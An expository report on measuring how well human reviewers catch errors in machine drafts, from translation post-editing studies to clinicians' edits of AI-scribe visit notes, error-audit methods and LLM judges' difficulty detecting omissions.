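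ISO is now revising the standard to cover newer software. DIN's *Translation services* (2026), the German edition of the draft, refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation and adds sections on generative AI and large language models. It also lists revision as a separate step after post-editing. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for a translation trade body, says the revision gives more weight to risk assessment and adds guidance on whether a text is suitable for post-editing. DIN is taking public comments until 11 November 2026, so the wording could still change.

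### Missed errors and needless changes

*Under-editing* means leaving errors in the text, and *over-editing* means changing text that was already acceptable. An editor can easily do both in one document and also introduce new errors.

Koponen and Salmi classified every word in their five students' versions. The English text had 385 words, and the draft combined sentences from three translation systems. The students had no dictionaries and no time limit, and finished in 13 to 23 minutes. They made 679 edits, of which 271 (40%) were unnecessary, and 36 of those introduced an error. In another 20 cases, a student tried to correct an error and got it wrong. They also missed 36 words that needed correction. If we count each wrong word as one draft error and leave out the 11 edits that were only partly necessary, the students corrected 377 of 433 errors, a catch rate of 87%.

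The student who edited least had an HTER of 26%, compared with 38% to 50% for the others, and accounted for more than half of all missed corrections. The student who edited most made 17 changes that were both needless and wrong, more than anyone else. In this experiment, a low edit rate went with missed errors. But there were only five students, and the draft was so poor that anyone who edited it lightly was almost bound to leave errors behind. Light editing would not necessarily leave errors in a draft with one wrong word in 300.

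Koponen and Salmi also summarise a larger analysis, de Almeida's 2013 doctoral thesis. Post-editors in that study failed to make essential changes in 11% to 15% of cases, depending on the language, and introduced errors in about 5%. They made changes that were a matter of preference in 16% to 25% of cases.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two kinds of editor on French translations of research abstracts about natural language processing. Sixteen were specialists in that field, and the researchers encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers. The other four came from a translation programme. The researchers call them translators, although the group could include students and linguists. The table gives the annotators' counts for the 24 drafts that both groups edited, with catch rates calculated from those counts.

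| | Specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Draft errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Draft errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Draft errors left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Catch rate | 72% | 54% |
| Correct text changed harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Introduced errors | 33 | 26 |

The published percentages are lower than these catch rates because their denominator includes changes to text that was already correct. The catch rates rise to 81% and 63% if each botched correction counts as one caught error plus one introduced error.

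Across all the texts in the study, the specialists edited far more than the translators, with an average HTER of 14% to 24%, depending on the translation system, compared with 7% to 11%. They caught more errors but also made twice as many needless changes. Heavier editing may not have caused the better result, because someone editing a translation of their own paper knows what it is supposed to say and which French terms the field uses.

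Automatic scores reflected little of the improvement that annotators found. Scores from COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, rose by less than one point out of 100 after editing. The annotators' quality score rose from 62 to 87 for the specialists' versions and to 78 for the translators' versions.

### Planted errors and highlighted words

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test with 24 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. Each edited the same 64 documents, which were medical abstracts and social media posts, with the English alongside. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a negation, swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym.

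Six of the translators saw plain text. The other 18 saw text with highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights marked one of three things: words that other translators had changed, words the translation model was uncertain about, or words flagged by a separate program trained to detect errors.

Without highlights, the translators corrected 44% of the planted errors. All six dealt with an invented addition, three noticed the missing negation, one noticed the swapped numbers, and none corrected any of three wrong acronyms. With highlights, the figure rose to between 60% and 63%. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 errors, but translators who had them still left 40% of the errors in place. Most translators who had highlights said afterwards that these had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. Because correction rates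 were higher with highlights, this is a good reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts to measure review.

Sarti and colleagues also had other translators count all the errors, planted or not, in a sample of the drafts and edited versions. The next table shows those counts and the share of characters each group changed across the whole task.

| Highlighted words | Italian: characters edited | Italian: errors afterwards | Dutch: characters edited | Dutch: errors afterwards |
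|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft before editing | – | 150 | – | 134 |
| None | 5% | 98 | 14% | 101 |
| Changed by other translators | 12% | 44 | 10% | 120 |
| Uncertain to the model | 13% | 119 | 11% | 84 |
| Flagged by the error detector | 16% | 99 | 9% | 134 |

One Italian group edited three times as much as another and ended with almost the same number of errors, 99 compared with 98. A third, with an edit rate between the two, had fewer than half as many. The Dutch figures are somewhat closer to a pattern in which more editing leaves fewer errors, but they don't fit it perfectly. Each group had only three translators, so one unusually good or careless person could change its result a lot. The totals also include both retained and introduced errors.

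Across the study, the researchers also found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the text improved. The fastest Dutch translators did change less of the medical abstracts, editing 3% of the characters compared with 11% to 12% for the others.

### Post-editing compared with translating from scratch

Post-editing spread because it saves time. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) reports that earlier research found it faster than translating from scratch, with translations of equal or better quality. One estimate is that post-editing raises a professional's daily output from 2,000 words to 3,500.

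The benefit of post-editing depends on the languages and the translator. *DivEMT* (2022), an experiment comparing post-editing with translating from scratch, found that translators generally had to edit more when working into languages that were less closely related to English or had more complex word forms. It also found that automatic quality scores for the software were a poor guide to how much translators would edit its output, so the benefit is hard to predict for a new language pair.

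Post-edited translations also retain traces of how they were made. Translated text tends to differ from text written directly in a language, for example by being simpler and more conventional. Linguists call this *translationese*. Toral examined whether post-editing leaves its own marks, known as *post-editese*, and concluded that it exaggerates the features of ordinary translationese.

The importance of this is debatable, since the same paper accepts that post-edited translations are at least as good as others, and a sentence can follow the machine's phrasing and still be accurate. But editors may keep words they would not have chosen themselves. A 20% edit rate therefore shows that the other 80% of the draft's wording was acceptable, or at least that nobody objected to it.

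### Reviewing without the source

The translators in these experiments missed many errors even though they could check every sentence against the original. For *On the correctness of machine translation* (2015), Koponen and Salmi gave 48 students Finnish machine translations of two newspaper articles to edit without the English originals. The students edited roughly 820 sentences that the software had got wrong and restored the correct meaning in 303 of them, or about 37%. They marked another 331 as unintelligible. Wrong word endings were much easier to repair from context than mistranslated idioms or missing content.

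At least the students usually knew something was wrong. Only three of the 120 machine-translated sentences were grammatical but had the wrong meaning, so bad Finnish was a fairly reliable warning. A modern draft with "continue" where the doctor said "stop" has no bad grammar to alert the reviewer. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), a study of literary prose translated by ChatGPT, argues that correcting AI-generated translations is different work from correcting older machine translation and should have its own quality expectations. The error counts by Minder and by Sarti come from dedicated translation systems, so they may not hold even for translators who now edit text from a language model.

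Translation is a closer precedent for professionals who can check a draft against its source, such as a radiologist who can look at the image again or a lawyer who can look up the case. A clinician signing notes at the end of the day is somewhere between the professional translators and the students, because they met the patient but may have to rely on memory for the details. An officer is in a similar position unless they replay the footage. The translators' catch rates are not a sound basis for forecasts about any of these groups. The large differences between individuals and the need to count missed errors, needless changes and introduced errors separately are more likely to carry over.

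Over-editing is harder to define outside translation. An assessor can usually tell from the source text whether a translator's change was necessary, but a clinician's edit may rest on facts outside the recording, so the assessor would have to know what the clinician knew. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting errors, because they then already know the right answer. The test is fair only if the reviewer could know it too. A clinician who never met the patient and has no recording, for example, can't fairly be blamed for missing a dose that was changed to another plausible one.

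## What clinicians change in AI-drafted visit notes

The University of California health systems at Davis and Irvine have published detailed figures on how clinicians edit drafts from ambient scribes. Davis measured how much its physicians changed the drafts and asked them which errors they had noticed. Irvine's researchers compared drafts with signed notes to identify the changes, then asked clinicians why they made them.

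### How much physicians changed at Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes the Davis pilot, in which 31 volunteer physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Across 960 notes, the median edit rate was 9.0%, and the middle half fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. The unedited share of 14.9% given earlier comes from the same 960 notes. The vendor separately calculated physicians' average edit rates over the pilot period, which ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, but had no average for some physicians.

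Family practice and internal medicine contributed 935 of the 960 notes, so the 9.0% mostly describes general medicine. Each physician used the scribe for between 10 and 809 notes, and heavy users can dominate the median because it weights every note equally.

The paper presents the 9.0% as the share of AI-generated words that physicians changed, but the vendor's formula divides the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions by the length of the final note. Adding 100 words to a 200-word draft gives 33%, although the whole draft survives, while cutting 100 words from the same draft gives 100%, although half of it survives. Physicians who trim their drafts therefore appear to edit more than physicians who add the same number of words.

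### The errors those physicians reported

The Davis researchers also asked each physician to assess 20 drafts from their own clinics. Most assessed fewer, for a total of 356, or 4.7% of the notes. Physicians reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). Another 33 (9.3%) misstated something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Four drafts (1.1%) contained or left out something that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

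Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another included an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

Physicians noticed these errors in their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit (median delay 3.9 hours), without an independent check against a recording. A physician who misses a wrong dose when reviewing a note will probably miss it again in the survey, so the true counts are likely higher. The survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included if writing the note without AI, so a physician who writes sparse notes would report fewer omissions than a thorough colleague with identical drafts. The published counts also seem to leave out errors rated 0 for harm, because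 the results table labels that row "no concerns".

The survey is still worth comparing with the edit rates. Physicians in the survey reported no concerns in 68% of the drafts they assessed, but only 14.9% of drafts in the edit-rate sample were left unedited. If the two samples are alike, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes despite having no errors to report in them. The samples may well differ, but the gap is wide enough that much of the editing probably had nothing to do with errors.

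Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) had the highest median edit rate of any specialty in the pilot, at 34.4%, even though their drafts had the best quality scores. They reported no concerns in any of the 26 drafts they assessed, so their high edit rate was not a sign that they thought the drafts were poor. The median rests on 21 notes, and the pilot had only three otolaryngologists, so it may reflect one person's habits.

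### Where the edits fall

Irvine has far more data on where clinicians edit. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* summarises the group's earlier count of edits. In that count, clinicians edited most notes before signing and edited the assessment and plan most intensively. The final notes were modestly shorter than the drafts.

The terminology study by Cho and colleagues is more detailed, but it counts only everyday and clinical terms from a dictionary. The table gives the mean count per note for each section.

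| Section | Everyday terms deleted | Everyday terms added | Clinical terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 18.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 13.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Results | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Physical exam | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Clinicians mostly delete text from the history. In the assessment and plan, they delete less and add about twice as many new terms, as expected, since they record their own reasoning there.

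Much of this editing involves whole sentences. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* aligned the sentences in 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections from a pilot of two scribes. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and reworded 52,542. The software matched two sentences only if they were at least 75% similar, so a thorough rewrite counts as one sentence dropped and one inserted. The researchers started with 98,311 pairs and excluded those where the clinician's text was empty or the specialty was missing. Some of the empty ones were presumably drafts that clinicians had rejected, so these figures would describe only the drafts they kept.

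Individual habits seem to matter more than specialty. Cho and colleagues identified 28 heavy editors, who removed a net average of 133 everyday terms per section, compared with about 17 for the 175 moderate editors. Surgeons cut somewhat more than primary care clinicians, who cut more than medical specialists, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.083). Because the test combined specialties into these broad groups, it could easily have missed a single unusual specialty, such as otolaryngology.

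### Sorting edits by purpose

To learn whether any of these changes fixed errors, someone has to classify them. The Irvine content analysis, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, and the taxonomy from Jeong and colleagues each supply part of a workable procedure:

1. Draw a sample of notes across specialties and clinicians, and include some unedited ones.
2. Align each draft with its signed version and mark every change. The Irvine team used the Myers algorithm, a standard way to find the differences between two texts.
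3. Split the marked changes into atomic edits, one for each reason the clinician had.
4. Label each edit as a correction, an addition, a removal, a change of certainty or a change of style.
5. Have at least two people label the same edits separately, compare their labels, tighten the definitions where they disagree, and repeat with fresh notes.

The next table applies these labels to an invented draft. The last column gives the evidence needed to count each edit as a caught error, with the recording as the reference standard.

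| Draft | Signed note | Purpose | Evidence of a caught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "twice a day" | "three times a day" | Correction | The physician said "three times" |
| (nothing) | "No known drug allergies." | Addition | The patient said so during the visit |
| "Parking was difficult." | (deleted) | Removal | Nobody mentioned parking |
| "has pneumonia" | "likely has pneumonia" | Certainty | The physician expressed doubt aloud |
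| "doing okay" | "stable" | Style | None, because the meaning is the same |

Coders who see only the draft and the edited note can describe what changed, but they need the recording to tell whether the draft was wrong. Even the first edit could be a slip. If the physician had said "twice" and meant it, the edit replaced a correct instruction with a wrong one.

Agreement between coders also needs care, because most edits lack any given label and two coders will agree on those by default. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

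κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each review the same 100 edits and label four as changes of certainty, but only two edits get that label from both. They agree on those two and on the 94 that neither labelled, so their observed agreement is 96%. By chance they would agree on (0.04 × 0.04) + (0.96 × 0.96), or about 92.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. This describes their agreement much better than 96% does, because only half of the edits each coder labelled were also labelled by the other.

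At Irvine, two researchers drafted a list of codes and found no substantively new kinds of edit after about 70 notes. Eight coders then practised on the same edits before coding independently. Their average kappa was 0.568, which is conventionally called "moderate" agreement. This figure averages all 11 codes and all 28 pairs of coders, so the coders may have agreed well on medications and badly on certainty. A safety team should report kappa for each label, particularly for corrections.

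### What Irvine's clinicians changed

The Irvine coders categorized 713 groups of edited sentences from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and orders were the most common subject, appearing in 40.0% of the groups, followed by symptoms (30.3%), medications (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Clinicians replaced everyday language with jargon, or the reverse, in 7.2% of groups, changed the level of certainty in 4.1% and changed the tone, such as by adding a courtesy, in 3.1%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one group could have several codes.

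The researchers conclude that clinicians "routinely revise" drafts to change factual details and clinical specificity. In one of many examples, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Others corrected misspelled names or changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit.

But most of the codes record what an edit was about, not why the clinician made it. Correcting a dose, adding a dose that nobody mentioned aloud and deleting an irrelevant drug all count as medication edits, so the 27.3% is not a rate of medication errors. The codes also have no category for condensing or rearranging text, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or moving surgical history into its own section, although the researchers describe this as one of five main themes. Given how many sentences clinicians dropped in the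 larger Irvine datasets, the missing category could be among the biggest.

### Why they changed it

In the interview study, the Irvine researchers showed 30 clinicians examples of edits and asked them to explain the edits. The researchers grouped the answers into four reasons. The table shows how many clinicians mentioned each.

| Reason for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Subspecialists (of 15) |
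|---|---|---|
| Correct factual, transcription and attribution errors | 11 | 6 |
| Make the note precise and complete for the specialty | 12 | 13 |
| Meet billing, coding and legal requirements | 12 | 13 |
| Make the note professional and quick to read | 13 | 13 |

Fewer clinicians mentioned correcting errors than any other reason for editing. This doesn't prove that corrections are rare, because the study counted the clinicians who mentioned each reason, not the edits they made. The second group also includes some draft errors, because it covers facts from the visit that the draft left out.

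The errors they described could be serious. Drafts sometimes assigned other people's medical details to the patient, including a spouse's organ transplant. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included that conversation in the note.

Other edits came from requirements outside the consultation. A neurosurgeon said that insurers want to see a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before they approve an operation, so the note has to make that history clear. An oncology clinician lists the details of a consent discussion more fully than anyone would say them to a patient, because billing requires it. Clinicians also change everyday language into medical terms. If a doctor asks about black stool and the patient has had none, the doctor wants the note to read "patient denies melena".

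Several interviewees had changed how they talk so that the scribe would produce better drafts. When a patient points at a rash, one of them says aloud that it is on the right arm. Others narrate the physical exam as they perform it, or summarise the plan at the end of the visit. These habits should reduce editing over time, even if the software stays the same. If a clinic's edit rate falls over six months, clinicians may have learned to dictate to the scribe rather than become complacent about reviewing its drafts.

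The interviewees were mostly frequent users who volunteered, and two appear to have co-written the paper. Clinicians who stopped using the scribe might have put errors higher on the list.

### Changes of certainty

Edits to how certain a note sounds are among the hardest to interpret, because clinicians can make the same change for different reasons. One interviewee complained that when she says "possibly this", the draft states it as definite, which is a drafting error. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. That edit can make a note more cautious than anything the doctor said during the visit.

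To measure these changes on a large scale, the hedging study compiled 536 terms that affect certainty, labelled each as raising or lowering it, and compared sentences before and after rewording. In 4,803 sections, reworded text gained hedging where it had none, and in 3,135 it lost all its hedging. Of the 6,568 sections with relevant edits, 3,440 became more uncertain, 2,516 became more certain and 612 moved in neither direction. The researchers conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts more tentative.

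Longer text could explain most of that shift. The number of hedging terms in reworded text rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the text also grew by 43%. Based on the study's averages, the rate was about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after. The list of terms includes common words such as "or" and "if", and 386 of its 536 terms count as uncertain while only 46 count as certain, so almost any longer sentence will score as more tentative.

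The scoring can also miss real changes. The most common single substitution was "likely" to "possibly", which occurred 71 times and clearly weakens a diagnosis. Both words probably carry the same "more uncertain" label, in which case the swap cancels out and scores zero. Comparing a few hundred certainty edits with the transcript would be more informative than counting terms in 60,000 sections.

### Edits that the software's input doesn't support

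Jeong and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and Abridge, drew their 30,000 encounters from several US institutions and more than 50 specialties. The language model described the likely intent behind each atomic edit. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions and combined the patterns with findings from the Irvine studies to produce three pairs of categories.

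| Question | Categories |
|---|---|
| Does the edit alter clinical content? | *Clinical*: corrects a fact, restores an omission, condenses, adjusts how specific a statement is, or adjusts its certainty. *Non-clinical*: changes layout, grammar or wording only. |
| Does the input support it? (clinical edits only) | *Grounded*: the input explains the change. *Ungrounded*: the new content contradicts the input, is missing from it, or is an uncertain inference from it. |
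| Would other clinicians make it? | *Global*: most would, given the same draft. *Personal*: it reflects one clinician's preferences. |

The taxonomy builds on the Irvine findings, so its resemblance to them isn't independent confirmation. Two of the Irvine studies also used Abridge's scribe, so much of this evidence concerns a single company's product. Abridge also has a commercial interest in how people interpret edits, because its software could hardly have prevented the need for an edit that the input doesn't support.

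The estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit comes from two steps. A language model tagged all the encounters and flagged 57%. One author then read 20 encounters and judged that 80% were true cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With a sample of only 20, the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. Any ungrounded edits the model failed to flag would raise the estimate.

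An ungrounded edit may be correct, like the late laboratory result described earlier, or it may introduce an error. If the physician misremembers and adds the next patient's result instead, the edit looks the same in the data. When the recording is the reference standard, neither edit shows that the physician caught an error in the draft, because the draft omitted nothing said during the visit.

The taxonomy narrows the search for caught errors. Grounded corrections and grounded restorations of omitted facts are the edits most likely to be caught errors, so a safety team could have people read only those, though it would have to allow for the tagging model's mistakes. The model agreed with nurse practitioners on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases, and on whether it was global or personal in 13 of 25, about the rate expected by chance. For 117 of 150 edits to one set of drafts,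 it agreed with existing clinician annotations on whether the edit was grounded. All these checks used simulated edits to discharge summaries, so accuracy on real visit notes could be better or worse.

### Simulated edits to discharge summaries

A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, and software drafts it from the patient's existing records instead of a conversation. Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to these summaries because, they report, clinicians' real edits from deployed tools are not publicly available. Three small language models drafted the section on the hospital course for 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records. A larger model then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written at the time.

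Restoring omissions made up 29% to 39% of the simulated content changes, depending on which model wrote the draft, and correcting facts made up 18% to 21%. The edited summaries were far longer than the drafts, and one model's average rose from 107 words to 305. These figures measure how much the drafts differed from a clinician's summary, but because the simulation told the editing model to add everything that was missing, they don't measure how many of those differences a busy clinician would correct.

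The researchers retrained the three drafting models on the edited summaries to test what happens if a developer treats every edit as a correction. The new drafts resembled clinicians' summaries more closely but contained more statements that the patient's records didn't support. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training avoided most of the damage. The models trained on unfiltered edits had learned to add the kind of detail that clinicians add, but had no source for it. A hospital that counts every edit as a caught error will likewise overstate how many errors its clinicians catch.

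### The errors nobody edited

The Irvine content analysis drew its 200 notes from those that clinicians had edited, and its coders labelled only the sentences that had changed. If a draft said "left knee" when the patient had hurt the right one, and the clinician signed the note without correcting it, the coders would not have labelled that sentence. The terminology and hedging studies included unedited sections, but their data don't distinguish wrong sentences that were left unedited from correct ones. Jeong and colleagues' taxonomy likewise has no category for edits that clinicians should have made but didn't.

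Davis came closest to counting such errors, because its physicians assessed the whole draft. But the researchers didn't link the survey answers to the edits, so they can't say how many of the 19 drafts with a serious error were still wrong after signing. If serious errors were as common in all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts had one. If physicians also left 14.9% of those drafts unedited, they signed about 60 notes with a serious error and no changes. That number could be zero if physicians edited every draft with a serious error. The total number of signed notes with a serious error could also be much higher than 60, because a physician can reword a plan and leave the wrong metformin dose in it.

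Davis could use its existing data to check whether each error a physician reported is still in the signed note. This would show how often physicians corrected the errors they noticed. To find the errors they missed, someone else would have to compare the unchanged sentences with the recording.

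## Counting the errors that remain

To count retained errors, someone has to compare signed documents with evidence of what happened. This takes much longer than calculating an edit rate, so it normally covers only a sample:

1. Draw signed documents at random from each reviewer's work, including documents they signed unchanged.
2. Obtain a reference standard for each one, such as the audio recording.
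3. List the errors in the machine draft without looking at the signed version.
4. Check whether each error is still in the signed version, and look there for introduced errors.
5. Grade the severity of each error against written definitions.
6. Have a second rater repeat steps 3 to 5 independently, and report how often the two agree.

Edits show where the clinician found a problem, so a rater who sees them first will find the caught errors more easily than the missed ones, which inflates the catch rate. Omissions need a separate pass, in which the rater lists the facts in the recording before reading the draft, then checks the draft for each one.

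Clinicians who know which notes an auditor will check may review those notes more carefully. If privacy rules allow, it is safer to keep every recording for a few weeks and choose the sample of notes after clinicians have signed them.

The next table shows the result for one invented visit.

| Recording | Machine draft | Signed note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril 10 mg | Lisinopril 20 mg | Lisinopril 10 mg | Caught |
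| Penicillin allergy | (nothing) | (nothing) | Retained omission |
| Blood test to be booked | Blood test done | Blood test done | Retained commission |
| Return in three months | Return in three months | Return in three weeks | Introduced |

The clinician caught one of the draft's three errors, a catch rate of 33%, but added a new one, so the signed note also has three errors.

### What each reference standard leaves out

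| Reference standard | What it can settle | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | What people said | Anything they saw, felt or did in silence |
| Transcript | The same, and faster to search | Its own speech recognition errors |
| Patient's record | Past results, prescriptions and diagnoses | What people said at the visit, or errors already in the record |
| Cited source | Whether it exists and supports the sentence | Other sources the document should have cited |

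A rater who has only the audio of a visit may find no support for a true statement in the note. For example, a doctor might press a patient's abdomen, find it tender, and add "abdomen tender" to the note without saying so aloud. Raters need a "cannot tell" category for such cases, and someone should ask the doctor about them while she still remembers the visit.

Audio recordings miss information that people show instead of saying. In the simulated medication histories in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, the scribe made 10 omissions with video and 358 with audio alone. Its accuracy on the strength and form of each medicine fell from 97% to 28% without video. A rater who had only the audio would have missed much of the same information.

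Errors are also hard to count in notes from interpreted visits. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated encounters containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes, and the other carried 12. A rater who understands only the interpreter's English would mark those notes as accurate.

A note that a clinician wrote by hand can be a flawed answer key for checking an AI draft. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 such notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. AI models did the auditing and no human confirmed the counts, so the true figures may be lower, but scoring an AI scribe against those notes would still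 penalise it for some correct statements.

### Severity and agreement

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) grade errors on three levels. A *critical* error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a *supporting* error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a *peripheral* error has no plausible consequence. The Davis physicians' 0-to-5 harm scale is an alternative.

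Written definitions seem to help graders agree. Two AI models that graded facts without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18, while two models that used one reached 0.66. The models and most of the facts were different, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

Grades also depend on what the rater sees. In the study by Fox and colleagues, a physician on the research team graded 24 facts blind in under eight minutes. An AI model had called ten of these facts critical and flagged notes for leaving them out. The physician agreed about one of the ten at first, and about six after seeing the model's reasoning. The six included advice to avoid certain painkillers because of kidney risk. The physician may have overlooked the context the first time or deferred to the model the second time, and the study rightly reports both results.

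Clinicians can also disagree about whether something is an error. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. An error count from a single rater therefore depends partly on who the rater is. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), two specialists scored each note, and one cardiology rater consistently gave lower scores than the others.

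Studies should report how many notes both raters checked alongside the agreement figure. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), an evaluation of AI-drafted notes, measured agreement on only ten notes. Its adjudicators were also not blinded, so it treats its corrected precision (the share of flags that were right) as an upper bound.

### A census of three AI scribes

*One note in three* is an unusually detailed count. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these consultations, 57 were recorded UK primary care visits with actors as patients, 45 were US clinic visits and 40 were scenarios the researchers had written. One scribe produced two versions of each note, and there were 565 notes in total.

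An AI model searched each note in twelve passes, most of them aimed at one known kind of failure. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two models from different developers then read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. The models accepted 618 candidates, about 10% of those reviewed. Because several passes could report the same error, the researchers estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

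Of the notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures involved allergies and medication. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another recorded an aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Two of the scribes reported physical examination findings for telephone consultations. In one visit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied.

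The scribes had no patient records, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since 43.4% of the notes from the UK recordings had a failure, compared with 13.5% of those from the smallest group of written scenarios.

The researchers then tested how much the count depended on the reviewer. They used 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. They gave the stricter of the two models a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

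| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, told to reject | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, told to reject | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Stricter model, told to be lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction alone raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. The effect was largest for text under the wrong heading, where the full panel accepted 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. This is presumably because misplaced text is worth fixing but easy to excuse.

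Neither rate is the true one. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But both also judged every rejected candidate they saw to be a genuine error, nine for one reviewer and four for the other. Either the models were stricter than clinicians would be, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. A hospital doing its own count should write the raters' instruction before it starts and keep it fixed. Otherwise, a change in error rates between quarters may only reflect a change in the raters' standard.

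The census audited unsigned drafts that nobody had reviewed or corrected, so the 31.3% is a rate of draft errors and doesn't measure how many would have remained after review and signing. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this and say the obvious next step is to study what reviewers catch. They work on automated evaluation (the lead author's address is at Composo), so they have an interest in showing that scribes need it. But they have published their prompts, verdicts and findings for others to check.

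The missing study also matters for regulation. Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain a scribe that summarises a consultation for clinician review does not count as a medical device, and that this classification depends on the clinician's review.

Brief PubMed and web searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared signed AI-assisted notes with the audio, but they could have missed one. A study of dictated notes followed errors through to the signed version, but recent work on AI scribes mostly assesses drafts. HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* describes one comparison, in which blinded raters scored notes that 11 AI tools and 18 people produced from the same five recorded cases.

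Palm and colleagues, several of whom worked for the scribe vendor Suki, came closer to an error count. Their raters, who had the audio but did not know whether a physician or the AI had written each note, found hallucinations in 31% of AI drafts and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. Without such a baseline, an auditor who checks only AI-assisted notes might blame the software for errors that physicians also make unaided.

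### Why automated judges miss omissions

Checking notes by hand is slow, so some evaluators use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested judges on 495 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one error. In 293 copies a fact was missing, and in the other 202 something had been added or altered.

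Each judge's accuracy was how often it scored the flawed copy below the clean one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs had accuracies between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Omissions are probably hard for the judge to detect because they leave no text to check, and the question "is anything missing?" doesn't specify what to look for. Rewording the question, asking it eight times and optimising the prompt with software all failed to produce a usable detector.

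Turning the question into a list helped. One model extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, an audit grades their severity, and another model marks each fact "present" or "absent" in the note. If any critical fact is absent, the system flags the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt for both listing and checking the facts, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

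The answers about each fact have to stay separate because the system checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changes an average. On a smaller test set, averaging the answers into a score caught 7.6% of omissions, while using the same answers to flag any absent critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate.

These results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers also built the test notes by listing facts from transcripts. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler fact-listing judge, which used its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, ranked the pairs about as well.

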